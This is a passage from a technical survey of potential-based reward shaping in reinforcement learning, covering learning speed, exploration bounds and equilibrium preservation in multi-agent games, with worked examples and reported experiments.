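The proof leaves the added rewards out of the history. Lidayan and colleagues justify this by saying that the agent knows F from the start, so receiving it should not change the agent's beliefs. The conversion argument relies on the same assumption. If the designer based the potential on the goal's location and the agent does not know the potential, the shaped rewards are evidence about the task, and the theorem does not cover what the agent can gain from them.

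The guarantee holds approximately for a planner that looks only k steps ahead. Its loss in the original task is at most 2γᵏ[φ_max + γR_max/(1 − γ)], where φ_max and R_max are the largest absolute values of the potential and the task reward. If γ = 0.9 and both maxima equal 1, looking 50 steps ahead limits the loss to about 0.10.

Preserving the best learning algorithm does not ensure that the agent learns the best policy for its task. For example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that offers a guaranteed food reward of 21. A nearby bush has better food with probability 10%, and going there gives a reward of −5. If the discount factor γ is low enough, the best learner eats the weed and never finds out whether the bush has better food.

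Lidayan and colleagues had a program search for a good algorithm for learning which of two levers to pull. The levers paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the algorithm had ten pulls and did not know which lever was which. Early in the search, the algorithms switched levers too much, so Lidayan and colleagues rewarded them for pulling the first lever that had paid out. When the number of such pulls was used as a potential, the program still converged on an optimal algorithm. When the number was used directly as a reward, the program settled on an algorithm that kept pulling the 0.1 lever whenever that lever paid first.

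Potentials over histories are less safe when an ordinary learner trains over many separate runs. What the agent has learned carries over from one run to the next, so setting φ to 0 at the end of each run would make little sense. The method of Forbes and colleagues takes back all bonuses on the last step, and Lidayan and colleagues criticize it for treating observations as if they lost their value there. But if φ is not 0 at the end of a run, a policy can gain by raising φ. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require that φ never decreases and has an upper limit. It must then eventually almost stop growing, after which a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the task. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes.

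They tested such a potential on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. With a direct reward for distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. An ordinary potential equal to the current distance preserved the optimal policy but did not help, possibly because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, the car never lost that reward and learned to reach the goal sooner.

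## Measuring whether the new reward speeds learning

Ng, Harada and Russell found that a potential based on distance to the goal helped their grid-world learner reach it sooner, even when they halved the potential. Their theorem shows that the original and shaped rewards have the same best policies, but it does not predict how quickly a learner will find them. It also holds for a potential that encourages the learner to move away from the goal.

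The corridor illustrates how much learning speed can vary. Suppose a Q-learner starts every run in state 0, with a table of zeros and α = 1. It always picks the move with the higher value and breaks ties at random. The four rewards below have the same optimal policy.

| Potential in states 0 to 3 | First run | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps on average | 13, 8 and 5 steps on average, then always 4 |
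| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 8 steps on average | 4 steps |
| −4, −3, −2, −1 (distance to the goal) | Reaches the goal with probability 1/16, otherwise loops forever | 4 steps after a success |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 (reversed distance) | Reaches the goal with probability 1/8, otherwise loops forever | Loops forever, even after a success |

The second and third potentials rank the cells in the same order, since adding 4 to the third and dividing the result by 4 gives the second. Yet one makes the learner much faster and the other usually traps it. Real learners make occasional random moves, so they would eventually escape, but only after wasting many steps.

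### Fitting the potential to the starting values

The distance potential fails here because walking into the wall earns 0.4. This raises the estimate for "left" above the estimate of 0 for the untried "right", so the learner walks into the wall again. Müller and Kudenko explain such failures with the threshold from the previous section. If every Q-value starts at q, a first update raises an action's value only when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. Ideally, moves to a higher potential, and no others, would earn more than this threshold.

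If each ordinary step has the same task reward r, a constant can remove r and q from the comparison. Adding k to the potential of every nonterminal state changes the shaped reward for an ordinary move by γk − k = −(1 − γ)k. We want the task reward plus this change to equal the threshold:

r − (1 − γ)k = (1 − γ)q, so k = r/(1 − γ) − q.

With this k, a first update raises an action's value exactly when γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is positive.

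In the corridor r and q are both 0, so the formula gives k = 0 and leaves the distance potential unchanged. The discount still causes a problem. When Φ(s) is negative, a move that lowers the potential by less than (1 − γ)|Φ(s)|/γ earns a positive shaping reward. In state 0 this margin is 0.1 × 4/0.9 = 0.44, so staying in place earns a positive reward. With positive potentials, small improvements earn a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko solve this with a potential that grows exponentially with progress. On a 25-by-25 grid with their base of 32, each step towards the goal multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which exceeds the factor of 1.053 needed to outweigh the discount when γ = 0.95.

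The end of a run also limits how large the potential can be. Reaching the goal should earn more than the threshold, and ending anywhere else should not. With a goal reward of 1 and r = q = 0, this requires every potential to be between 0 and 1. Adding 4 to the corridor's distance potential fixes the ordinary moves, but the last move then earns 1 − 3 = −2. Dividing the shifted potential by 4 gives the one in the second row of the table.

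Müller and Kudenko tested the constant in a grid world where the potential was based on the true distance to the goal. They used starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, with five training runs for each combination of constant and starting value. When only the goal had a reward, the learner found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting values. With any other constant, its performance did not improve, even though the potential contained all the information it needed.

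A second version of the task gave −1 for every step. With γ = 0.95 and q = 0, the matching constant is −20, so ending a run added 20 to the reward, even when the run stopped at the limit of 250 steps. Some learners converged very quickly, while others kept returning to a cell where an earlier run had timed out.

They also trained neural networks on two control tasks with γ = 0.99. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. Constants of zero or more led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping. Agents with negative constants let the pole fall almost immediately, which makes sense because a constant of −100 adds 100 to the reward for ending a run. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the potential was the car's speed, only constants of 0 and −100 reliably led to a solution, and −100 worked best. A suitable constant therefore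 depends on the task's reward as well as on the potential.

### How far ahead the learner has to look

Another way to predict learning speed is by how soon the reward separates good moves from bad ones, which Laud and DeJong (2003) measure with the reward horizon in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the optimal policy visits, a learner can find the best move by considering only the next H rewards. The returns must also not be too noisy compared with the differences between them.

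Their algorithm works outwards from the starting state. In a state it has not yet solved, it tries every plan of H steps often enough to identify the best one, then fixes that plan's first move. It stops once enough runs in a row have visited only solved states. The number of runs grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states the learner has to solve. These states belong to the critical region, the set of states the optimal policy can visit, so the size of the rest of the environment does not affect the number of runs.

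When moves never fail, there are 2ᴴ sequences of H moves to try from a state in the corridor.

| Reward | Smallest reward horizon | Sequences to try from state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 16 |
| Shaped with V∗ or the distance to the goal | 1 | 2 |
| Shaped with the reversed distance | 4 | 16 |
| Shaped with a constant potential of 2 | 10 | 1,024 |

The last row is high because a plan that has not finished after H steps still has a potential worth 2γᴴ, while going to the goal from state 0 is worth 0.729. The value 2γᴴ stays above 0.729 until H reaches 10.

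This ranking applies to Laud and DeJong's algorithm and may not hold for other algorithms. A constant potential of 2 makes a Q-learner optimistic, which can help it explore, even though it raises the reward horizon from 4 to 10. The distance potential has the shortest possible horizon, but it usually trapped the greedy Q-learner.

Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per run. They gave it a shaping reward after every action, every five actions or every fifteen, and averaged ten experiments for each setting. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 runs respectively, compared with 7,000 without shaping. But each delayed reward was the average over the interval, not the total, so waiting five actions also cut the total shaping reward to about a fifth. We therefore can't tell how much of the slower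 learning came from the delay and how much from the smaller total reward.

### Optimism in model-based learners

Model-based learners can use a potential to decide where to explore. R-max, a standard model-based algorithm, assumes that any move it has tried too few times leads to the highest possible return. It plans with this assumption, so it either collects a high return or learns something new. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-based Shaping in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the highest possible return with Φ(s), which can be much lower in unpromising states. R-max keeps its guarantee of efficient exploration if the potential is optimistic, meaning that Φ(s) ≥ V∗(s) in every state.

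Since Q'∗ = Q∗ − Φ, an optimistic Φ leaves no shaped value above 0, so an agent that assumes 0 for every untried move never underestimates one. A potential that is too low can stop the agent from exploring. Suppose a greedy agent knows that going left is worth 0.3 and has never tried going right, which is worth 0.9. If the potential leads it to value going right at 0.2, it will go left every time. Shaping has not changed the optimal policy, but the agent never collects the data it needs to find it.

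In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse how much such guidance can reduce the experience needed to learn. They modify UCBVI, a model-based algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the reward for moves it has rarely tried. After each run of H steps (H no longer means the reward horizon), UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, plans with the estimates and bonuses, and follows the resulting policy. Task rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the original algorithm can bound returns only by H, and it scales its bonuses to that bound.

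The modified algorithm also receives a rough value function Ṽ and a number β ≥ 1 such that

V∗(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s.

It uses them in two ways. First, the main part of the exploration bonus becomes

16β √(Ê[Ṽ(s')²] × ln(2|S||A|/δ) / N(s, a)),

where Ê is the average over next states seen so far, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried the move, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ sets the allowed probability of failure. If Ṽ is small, the bonus is small too and the agent wastes less time on the move. Second, the algorithm limits its own value estimate for each state to at most βṼ(s). With high probability, its estimates remain optimistic after both changes.

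The limit lets the agent ignore whole regions of the state space. If it takes action a in state s, it can expect at most r(s, a) plus the average of βṼ(s') over the next states. When this upper bound is at least Δ below V∗(s), the agent tries the action at most on the order of (βṼ_max/Δ)² times, where Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ. After that many tries, its estimate for a has fallen below V∗(s), while its estimate for the best action has not. It also stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

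For example, suppose the agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, four steps from a goal on the right, and a run lasts ten steps. It earns 1 for each step at the goal, so going straight there earns 6. Each step to the left reduces its time at the goal by two steps. The table shows the upper bound for each further step to the left if Ṽ equals V∗ but the algorithm allows for some error.

| Step to the left | Value of turning right instead | Bound, β = 1.2 | Bound, β = 1.5 | Bound, β = 1.9 |
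|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Second | 4 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1.2, the agent can rule out the first step and everything beyond it, but with β = 1.5 or 1.9 it can rule out only the second step onward. The gap Δ at the second step is 0.2 for β = 1.9 and 1 for β = 1.5, so the limit on wasted attempts is about 40 times higher for β = 1.9. The length of the corridor beyond the ruled-out step doesn't affect this limit.

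Gupta and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total return lost over T runs compared with always following the optimal policy. With high probability, it is at most of order

HβṼ_max √(|S_keep||A|TL) + β²Ṽ_max² √(H|B|) L × min(√(|S||A|)/Δ, βṼ_max √(H|B|)/Δ²).

S_keep is the set of states that remain after pruning, B is the set of moves at the edge of the pruned region, and L is a logarithm of T and the other quantities. The analysis can use whichever Δ gives the lowest bound.

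The first term dominates in the long run because it grows with √T, while the second grows logarithmically. The first term depends on S_keep instead of the full state space, and it has the factor HβṼ_max where the original algorithm has H². If pruning removes half of the states, the first term falls by a factor of √2. Because average regret per run falls as 1/√T, the agent then needs half as many runs to reach a given average.

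The experiments used small mazes with a single rewarded goal. The modified algorithm had the lowest regret overall, usually followed by a version that only limited the value estimates. Changing only the bonuses helped less. The gains were large when the agent started between a corridor to the goal and a dead end, but small in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Increasing β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but much larger values slowed learning. Letting the algorithm choose β from a list as it learned gave similar results, except when β was large.

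These results are strong evidence that a good estimate of V∗ can reduce the exploration needed, though Gupta and colleagues made their Ṽ by randomly rescaling the true V∗, which a designer would not have. The algorithm also never adds Ṽ to the reward, so the regret bound doesn't apply to a Q-learner that receives γṼ(s') − Ṽ(s) as a shaping reward.

### Recent trials with mixed results

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write shaping rewards for grid-world tasks. They trained agents on these rewards with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for 3,000 runs and measured how often the agents completed the original task. The language model wrote some rewards in a single attempt and revised others up to three times after short training trials. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

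| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and unlock a door (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Search a corridor of rooms (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Reach a goal across four rooms (FourRooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Move a ball, then unlock a door and fetch a box (BlockedUnlockPickup) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

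Shaping helped most when the agent had to complete several steps and the reward could mark each one. FourRooms has only one subgoal, and every shaped reward lowered the success rate there. Shaping made almost no difference in the last task, although it has four subgoals.

None of these rewards had to be potential-based, so a low score may mean slower learning or a different optimal policy. One reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. The agents saw only a small part of the grid at once, so the results are less certain to hold for fully observable tasks.

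Potential-based rewards can also make learning worse. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained tabular learners to collect rewards in a grid while obeying a safety rule. They compared two potentials over the states of a small automaton that tracked how close the agent was to breaking the rule. The first came from solving the automaton with a lower discount factor, and the second was the number of steps back to the automaton's initial state. With their own algorithm, the first potential made learning slightly unstable and led to a worse final policy, while the second made learning steadier and led to an optimal policy. With a Q-learner that was penalised for unsafe behaviour, the first potential produced a policy that was safe but collected no reward, while the second improved both safety and reward.

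Goodall and Belardinelli report these comparisons only as learning curves, and the optimal policy may have changed. In their main algorithm, the safety policy does not discount costs before a violation, but its shaping term includes a discount. This mismatch can change the optimal policy, as in the corridor with mismatched discounts. The poor result may therefore come from an incorrect shaping reward rather than slow learning.

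*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) tested whether rewards for individual proof steps help in training a language model. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can identify the first step that fails. In a failed proof, each step before the error received −0.05 and each step from the error onwards received −0.1. Every step of a correct proof received 1. Kim and Yun subtracted the average success rate on the problem from these scores and added the result to the usual training signal, which depends only on whether the whole proof is correct.

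In tests of a model called STP-Lean, a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. On the MiniF2F benchmark, training on whole proofs raised the share of solved problems by 1.2 percentage points, and adding rewards for single steps raised it by 2.5 points, from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, both methods finished at 19.0%, compared with 19.1% before training. The step rewards helped a little on MiniF2F and not at all on ProofNet, even though Lean's checks of the steps were reliable.

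### When the reward barely varies

Language models also train on rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Designers often judge this reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if its rewards vary little across the answers the language model currently gives.

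A simple policy shows the reason. Suppose it has one adjustable score θ_y for each answer y, and the probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ_y is

π(y) [r(y) − r̄],

where r̄ is the average reward under the policy. The squares of these terms sum to at most Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − r̄]², which is the variance of the reward. If the variance is tiny, the gradient is tiny too, and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models: the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer.

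Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.01 and answers B and C with probability 0.495 each. The last column shows how quickly the true quality of its answers starts to rise, per unit of step size, when the model trains on each reward.

| Reward used for training | A | B | C | Variance | Initial rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.044 |
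| Same ranking, but B and C almost equal | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0008 |
| Wrongly ranks B above A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.074 |

The second reward ranks every answer correctly, but it hardly distinguishes between the two answers the model usually gives. The third reward is less accurate, but at first it improves the answers about 88 times as fast. In the long run it leads the model to B, which is worse than A. Some training methods, including the one Kim and Yun used for whole proofs, divide rewards by their standard deviation. Doing so here would reduce the third reward's initial speed advantage to about 17 times.

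Razin and colleagues found support for the theory in experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters. They also proved that a reward that works well for one language model can have too little variance for another. The best reward for training therefore depends on the learner. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) accounts for this by measuring how informative a reward is from an estimate of how much it would improve the agent's current policy. The value can therefore change as the agent learns.

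Potential-based shaping can't fix low variance in the returns of complete answers to the same prompt. These answers all start from the same state, so shaping changes their returns by the same amount. Multiplying the reward by a constant greater than 1 increases the variance without changing the ranking of policies, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect.

### A test protocol

To test whether a new reward speeds learning, a designer should train on that reward but measure performance on the original one. The shaped return can be high even when the agent fails. With the distance potential, an agent that walks into the corridor's wall forever gets about 85% of the shaped return of one that goes straight to the goal. The designer should also record performance throughout training, because two learners with the same final policy may have needed very different amounts of experience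 to reach it.

A comparison of learning speed should count all the experience used, including any used to design the reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a simulated hopping robot, agents with revised rewards had an average return of 472 after 1,000 runs, compared with 453 without shaping. But revising the rewards took up to 600 more runs, and agents without shaping averaged 882 after 1,600. If a program writes the rewards, the designer should also test several of them, because results can vary more between rewards than between training runs. In DoorKey-8×8, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across rewards written by a language model, but 0.3 points across training runs with the same reward.

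The following comparisons help to identify where an improvement comes from.

| Training condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original reward, usual starting values | Whether shaping helps at all |
| Original reward, with Φ added to the starting Q-values | Whether the shaping reward has an error |
| Constant potential with the same average as Φ | Whether optimism or pessimism explains the effect |
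| Φ at half, double and four times its size | Whether the result depends on one lucky scale |
| Φ with its order of states reversed | How much a wrong potential costs |

The initialization theorem implies that, for a tabular Q-learner and a fixed potential, the second condition should give the same results as shaping, apart from chance. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a wrong discount factor or a nonzero potential at the end of a run. If the results match, the designer can get the same benefit by changing the initial Q-table instead of the reward.

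Testing the reversed potential matters most when the designer's knowledge may be wrong. In their work on potentials from a vision-language model, Müller and Kudenko argue that inaccurate labels can only reduce the gain in speed and do not risk a worse policy. This is true of the optimal policy, but not necessarily of the policy the agent has when training stops. In their earlier grid world, a perfect potential with the wrong constant left the agent without a useful policy after 250,000 steps. A designer should therefore compare the reversed potential with no shaping at the number of steps the real task allows.

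## Keeping the equilibria of a stochastic game

When several agents learn together, a new reward has to preserve the game's Nash equilibria, not just one agent's optimal policies. Potential-based shaping does this, even if every agent has a different potential. But it can affect which equilibrium the agents learn, and so how they play after learning ends.

### A separate potential for each agent

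Suppose agent i receives the extra reward

Fᵢ(s, s') = γΦᵢ(s') − Φᵢ(s),

where Φᵢ is its own potential. An agent without shaping has a potential of 0 everywhere. To prove that the equilibria stay the same, we fix the policies of all agents except i. Agent i then faces an ordinary MDP, and its best responses are the optimal policies of that MDP. Fᵢ depends only on the two states, so averaging over the others' actions doesn't change it. In the shaped game, agent i therefore faces the same MDP with Fᵢ added to its reward. By the 1999 theorem, both MDPs have the same optimal policies, so agent i's best responses stay the same. The other agents' potentials do not appear in this MDP, so they make no difference to it.

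The argument holds for every agent, whatever policies the others follow. If each policy in a set is a best response to the rest in one game, the same is true in the other game, so the two games have the same equilibria.

For every joint policy π, the values satisfy

V'ᵢ(s, π) = Vᵢ(s, π) − Φᵢ(s).

From any given state, each agent ranks all joint policies as it did before shaping. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that shaping therefore preserves any property that depends only on differences between expected returns or on their order. One such property is Pareto optimality, where no other joint policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off.

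Shaping still changes individual rewards. If two teammates have different potentials, they no longer receive the same reward after each move, so neither can infer the other's reward from its own. As with a single agent, the potentials must be 0 when a run ends.

Designers can now generate such potentials automatically. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a multimodal model compare the camera views of two robots at a time and judge which robot is contributing more to the team. It turns these judgments into potentials that sum to 1 across the active robots and are 0 in terminal states. At each step before the last, the robots' shaping rewards therefore sum to −(1 − γ), apart from a weighting factor, so one robot can get more only if another gets less. Over a whole run, however, each robot's shaping rewards sum to the negative of its starting potential.

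Robots can leave partway through these tasks. If a robot stops collecting rewards when it leaves, its potential must be 0 at that point too. Wang and colleagues also cite the 2015 claim that designers can safely add any reward as a changing potential. Behboudian and colleagues refuted that claim, but the potentials in *MARS-RA* don't depend on it.

### Two proofs and a converse

Two groups published the theorem in 2011. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) fix the other agents' policies and show that one agent's shaping rewards along a run add up to −Φᵢ(s₀), as they do for a single learner. Their proof assumes that each joint policy produces one fixed sequence of events. If moves or policies are random, the sum is still −Φᵢ(s₀) for every possible run, and therefore on average.

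Lu and colleagues instead treat each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs are the agents' equilibrium Q-values. They subtract Φᵢ(s) from all of agent i's payoffs, which leaves every comparison between agent i's actions unchanged. They then show that the resulting values satisfy the equations for the shaped game.

Devlin and Kudenko prove only that potential-based shaping is sufficient to keep the equilibria. Lu and colleagues also prove that it is necessary, but in a narrow sense. If a shaping reward Fᵢ(s, s') does not have the potential form, there may be some transition function and task reward for which the shaped game has an equilibrium that the original game does not.

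Their example is the single-agent counterexample from 1999 with other agents added whose actions have no effect. As with one agent, other added rewards can still be safe in a particular game. The theorem also covers only added rewards that depend on the current and next states, so it does not apply when they depend on the agents' actions.

### Rewards that depend on the others' actions

For agent i, the other agents' policies are part of the environment. A reward change that preserves agent i's best response to one partner may not preserve its best response to another. In the earlier example, changing the reward for (B, B) from 6 to −1 failed in this way when the partner played B. A safe change has to preserve agent i's best responses to every policy the others might use.

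In a one-shot game, where each agent acts once, the designer can multiply each agent's payoffs by a positive constant and add any function of the other agents' actions. An agent cannot affect the term added to its own payoffs, so its best responses stay the same. Tewolde (2021) proves in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that no other change preserves the Nash equilibria or the best responses of every game, provided that each new payoff depends only on the same agent's old payoff for the same outcome. To use any other change of this type, a designer has to know something about the particular game.

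Suppose we give agent 1 an extra 5 whenever agent 2 plays B. Agent 1's payoffs in the team game become:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 11 |

Agent 1 still gains 10 by matching a partner that plays A and 6 by matching a partner that plays B. All the equilibria stay the same, including the mixed one. But agent 1 now prefers (B, B), which gives it 11, to (A, A), which gives it 10. Potential-based shaping could not reverse that preference.

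The same kind of bonus can change the equilibria when the game has several steps. Suppose agent 1 chooses between two rooms and receives 1 for entering the left room and nothing for entering the right. Only agent 2 acts on the next step, and under its own reward its best action is A in the left room and B in the right. In equilibrium, agent 1 goes left.

Now suppose agent 1 gets a bonus of 2 whenever agent 2 plays B. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and going left is worth 1, so agent 1 goes right. Agent 1 cannot affect agent 2's action on the step when the bonus arrives, but it can affect that action by choosing the room one step earlier.

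This can happen even in a game with a single state, if the agents play it repeatedly and see each other's actions. Suppose agent 2 always copies agent 1's previous action. If agent 1 gets a bonus when agent 2 plays B, the bonus rewards agent 1 for having played B one step earlier. To use the other agents' actions safely, a designer can include the last joint action in the state and define a potential over this larger state. The shaping reward on the next step then cancels whatever was given for the joint action.

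### Rewards that put runs in the same order

A designer may want to replace a sparse reward instead of adding to it. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces it with a reward that a neural network learns by ranking runs. Abboud and Gal call two rewards total-order equivalent if both rewards put every pair of runs in the same order by return. Earlier work showed that such rewards give a single agent the same optimal policies when moves never fail. Abboud and Gal apply this result to each agent in a game while holding the others' policies fixed, and conclude that the set of Nash equilibria does not change.

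The argument works if both the environment and the other agents are deterministic. Each deterministic strategy of agent i then produces exactly one run from a given state. The best response is the strategy that produces the highest-ranked run, which is the same under both rewards. Randomizing cannot help agent i, because the average over several runs is never better than the best of them.

Abboud and Gal state the assumption about the environment, but their proof also needs the other agents to act without randomness, although their definition of a policy allows it. The proof therefore covers only pure equilibria, in which no agent randomizes. The team game shows what can go wrong with the rest. Suppose we change the payoff for (A, A) from 10 to 100. The order of all the outcomes is the same as before, and so are the two pure equilibria. But against a partner that plays A one time in five,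 the best response changes:

| Payoff for (A, A) | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Probability of A in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.8 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.057 |

Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, draw the same distinction for two-player games. Applying an increasing function to each player's payoffs preserves the pure equilibria. To preserve the mixed equilibria as well, they use the transformation Tewolde studied, which multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adds a function of the other player's action.

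In practice, the network only approximates the required order. It compares segments of 16 steps, but in most of the experiments the task reward arrives every 20 steps, so some segments contain no reward. The learned reward also depends only on one agent's observation and action.

Abboud and Gal tested the learned reward on grids where up to 32 agents had to reach a series of targets without colliding, each seeing only the cells around it. When rewards were delayed, agents with the learned reward generally collected more of the original reward than agents with no shaping or with a potential based on distance. When rewards came at every step, the learned reward gave no advantage. With too little exploration, some agents moved back and forth to collect small rewards. The equilibrium result does not explain the faster learning, and its assumptions do not hold exactly in these experiments.

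### Rewarding one agent for another's success

Designers who want cooperation sometimes reward an agent when its partner does well. Garrido-Merchán uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that this creates a different game. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

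Now suppose each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. Each then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if both defect. Cooperating gives a player more than defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium.

In a single round, giving agent 1 an extra 3 whenever agent 2 cooperates does not change which action is better for agent 1, because it receives the 3 whether or not it cooperates itself. But agent 2's reward depends on what agent 1 does, so adding that reward to agent 1's own does change which action is better for agent 1.

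Adding the rewards does not always lead to mutual cooperation either. If a lone defector receives 7 instead of 5, the rewards sum to 7 when exactly one player defects, which is more than the 6 for mutual cooperation. The two outcomes with a lone defector are then the pure equilibria.

Sometimes a designer needs to change the equilibria. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, drivers choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road whose cost equals the share of drivers using it. Everyone takes the second road, so each driver's cost is 1. A toll equal to the second road's travel cost doubles the total cost of using it, so traffic splits evenly and the average travel cost, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75. No change that preserves the equilibria could achieve this, because the original game has no better equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán recommends reporting such a reward as a change to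 the problem rather than a faster way to solve it.

### How a potential can lead to the worse equilibrium

The proof of invariance compares one agent's policies while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but agents that are still learning respond to one another. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that unshaped agents will keep their equilibrium policies when another agent receives shaping. This is true only if the agents are already at an equilibrium.

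We can see the difference by spreading the team game over two steps. The joint action leads from a starting state to one of four outcome states. Leaving the outcome state ends the run and gives both agents the usual reward of 10 for (A, A), 6 for (B, B) or 0 for a mismatch. With γ = 0.9, (A, A) has a value of 9 from the starting state and (B, B) has a value of 5.4.

If the (B, B) state has a potential of 20 and every other state has a potential of 0, the agents receive 0.9 × 20 = 18 when they enter the (B, B) state and 6 − 20 = −14 when they leave it. The total is 18 − 0.9 × 14 = 5.4, as before. But on the first visit, the agents receive the 18 before they have learned anything about the −14.

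Suppose two independent Q-learners start with tables of zeros, always choose the action with the higher value and break ties at random. Without shaping, the first visit to a matching outcome updates only their values for that outcome state. The second visit raises the value of the action each agent chose in the starting state, and they repeat that action from then on. Both matching outcomes are equally likely to be the first visited twice, so the agents settle on (A, A) half the time.

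With the potential on (B, B), one visit to that state is enough to make B look better than A. The agents reach (A, A) only if they visit it twice before they first visit (B, B), which has a probability of 1/4. These results hold for any positive learning rate up to 1:

| Potential | Probability of settling on (A, A) |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| 20 on the (B, B) state | 1/4 |
| 20 on the (A, A) state | 3/4 |
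| The true value of each outcome state: 10, 6, 0 and 0 | 1/2 |

The last row shows that an accurate potential doesn't always help the agents find the better equilibrium. It removes the delay, so the agents repeat the first match they find, but that match is as likely to be (B, B) as the better one. Lu and colleagues recommend using an estimate of the equilibrium value as the potential. In a game with several equilibria, that value can differ between them. Here the starting state is worth 9 at one pure equilibrium and 5.4 at the other.

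For a single Q-learner that keeps exploring, the early reward of 18 would only delay the switch to A. The learner would eventually correct its estimate for B to 5.4, find that A was worth 9, and switch. In the game, by the time an agent has corrected its estimate, its partner is also playing B, so B is the best response. If the partner plays A only 5% of the time, as exploration, A is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and B is worth 0.95 × 5.4 = 5.13. An agent should switch to A only if its partner plays A more than 3/8 of the time.

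The effect depends on the learning method. A policy-gradient learner that uses the full return would not respond to the 18, because its return already includes the later −14. Since the starting state has a potential of 0, shaping does not change the updates to the learner's first choice. Agents that know their own potentials can also remove the shaping from their rewards and play as they would have without it.

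### Experiments on equilibrium selection

Devlin and Kudenko tested this effect in a similar game, where agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a coordination state. In the coordination state, both agents choose an action and receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, and so is taking the safe route. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better by taking the safe route. With a partner that acts at random, the coordination state is worth 0 on average, so agents that have not yet learned to match have good reason to avoid it.

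The agents were independent Q-learners that mostly chose the action with the highest estimated value. Each experiment lasted 100,000 runs, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated it 100 times. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time.

A potential of 5 at the start, 10 in the coordination state and 15 after a match raised the match rate to 100%. After 2,000 runs, these agents were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. When Devlin and Kudenko instead put the potential of 15 on the mismatch, the agents matched 0% of the time and settled on the safe route after about 10,000 runs. The unshaped agents needed 29,000 runs to settle.

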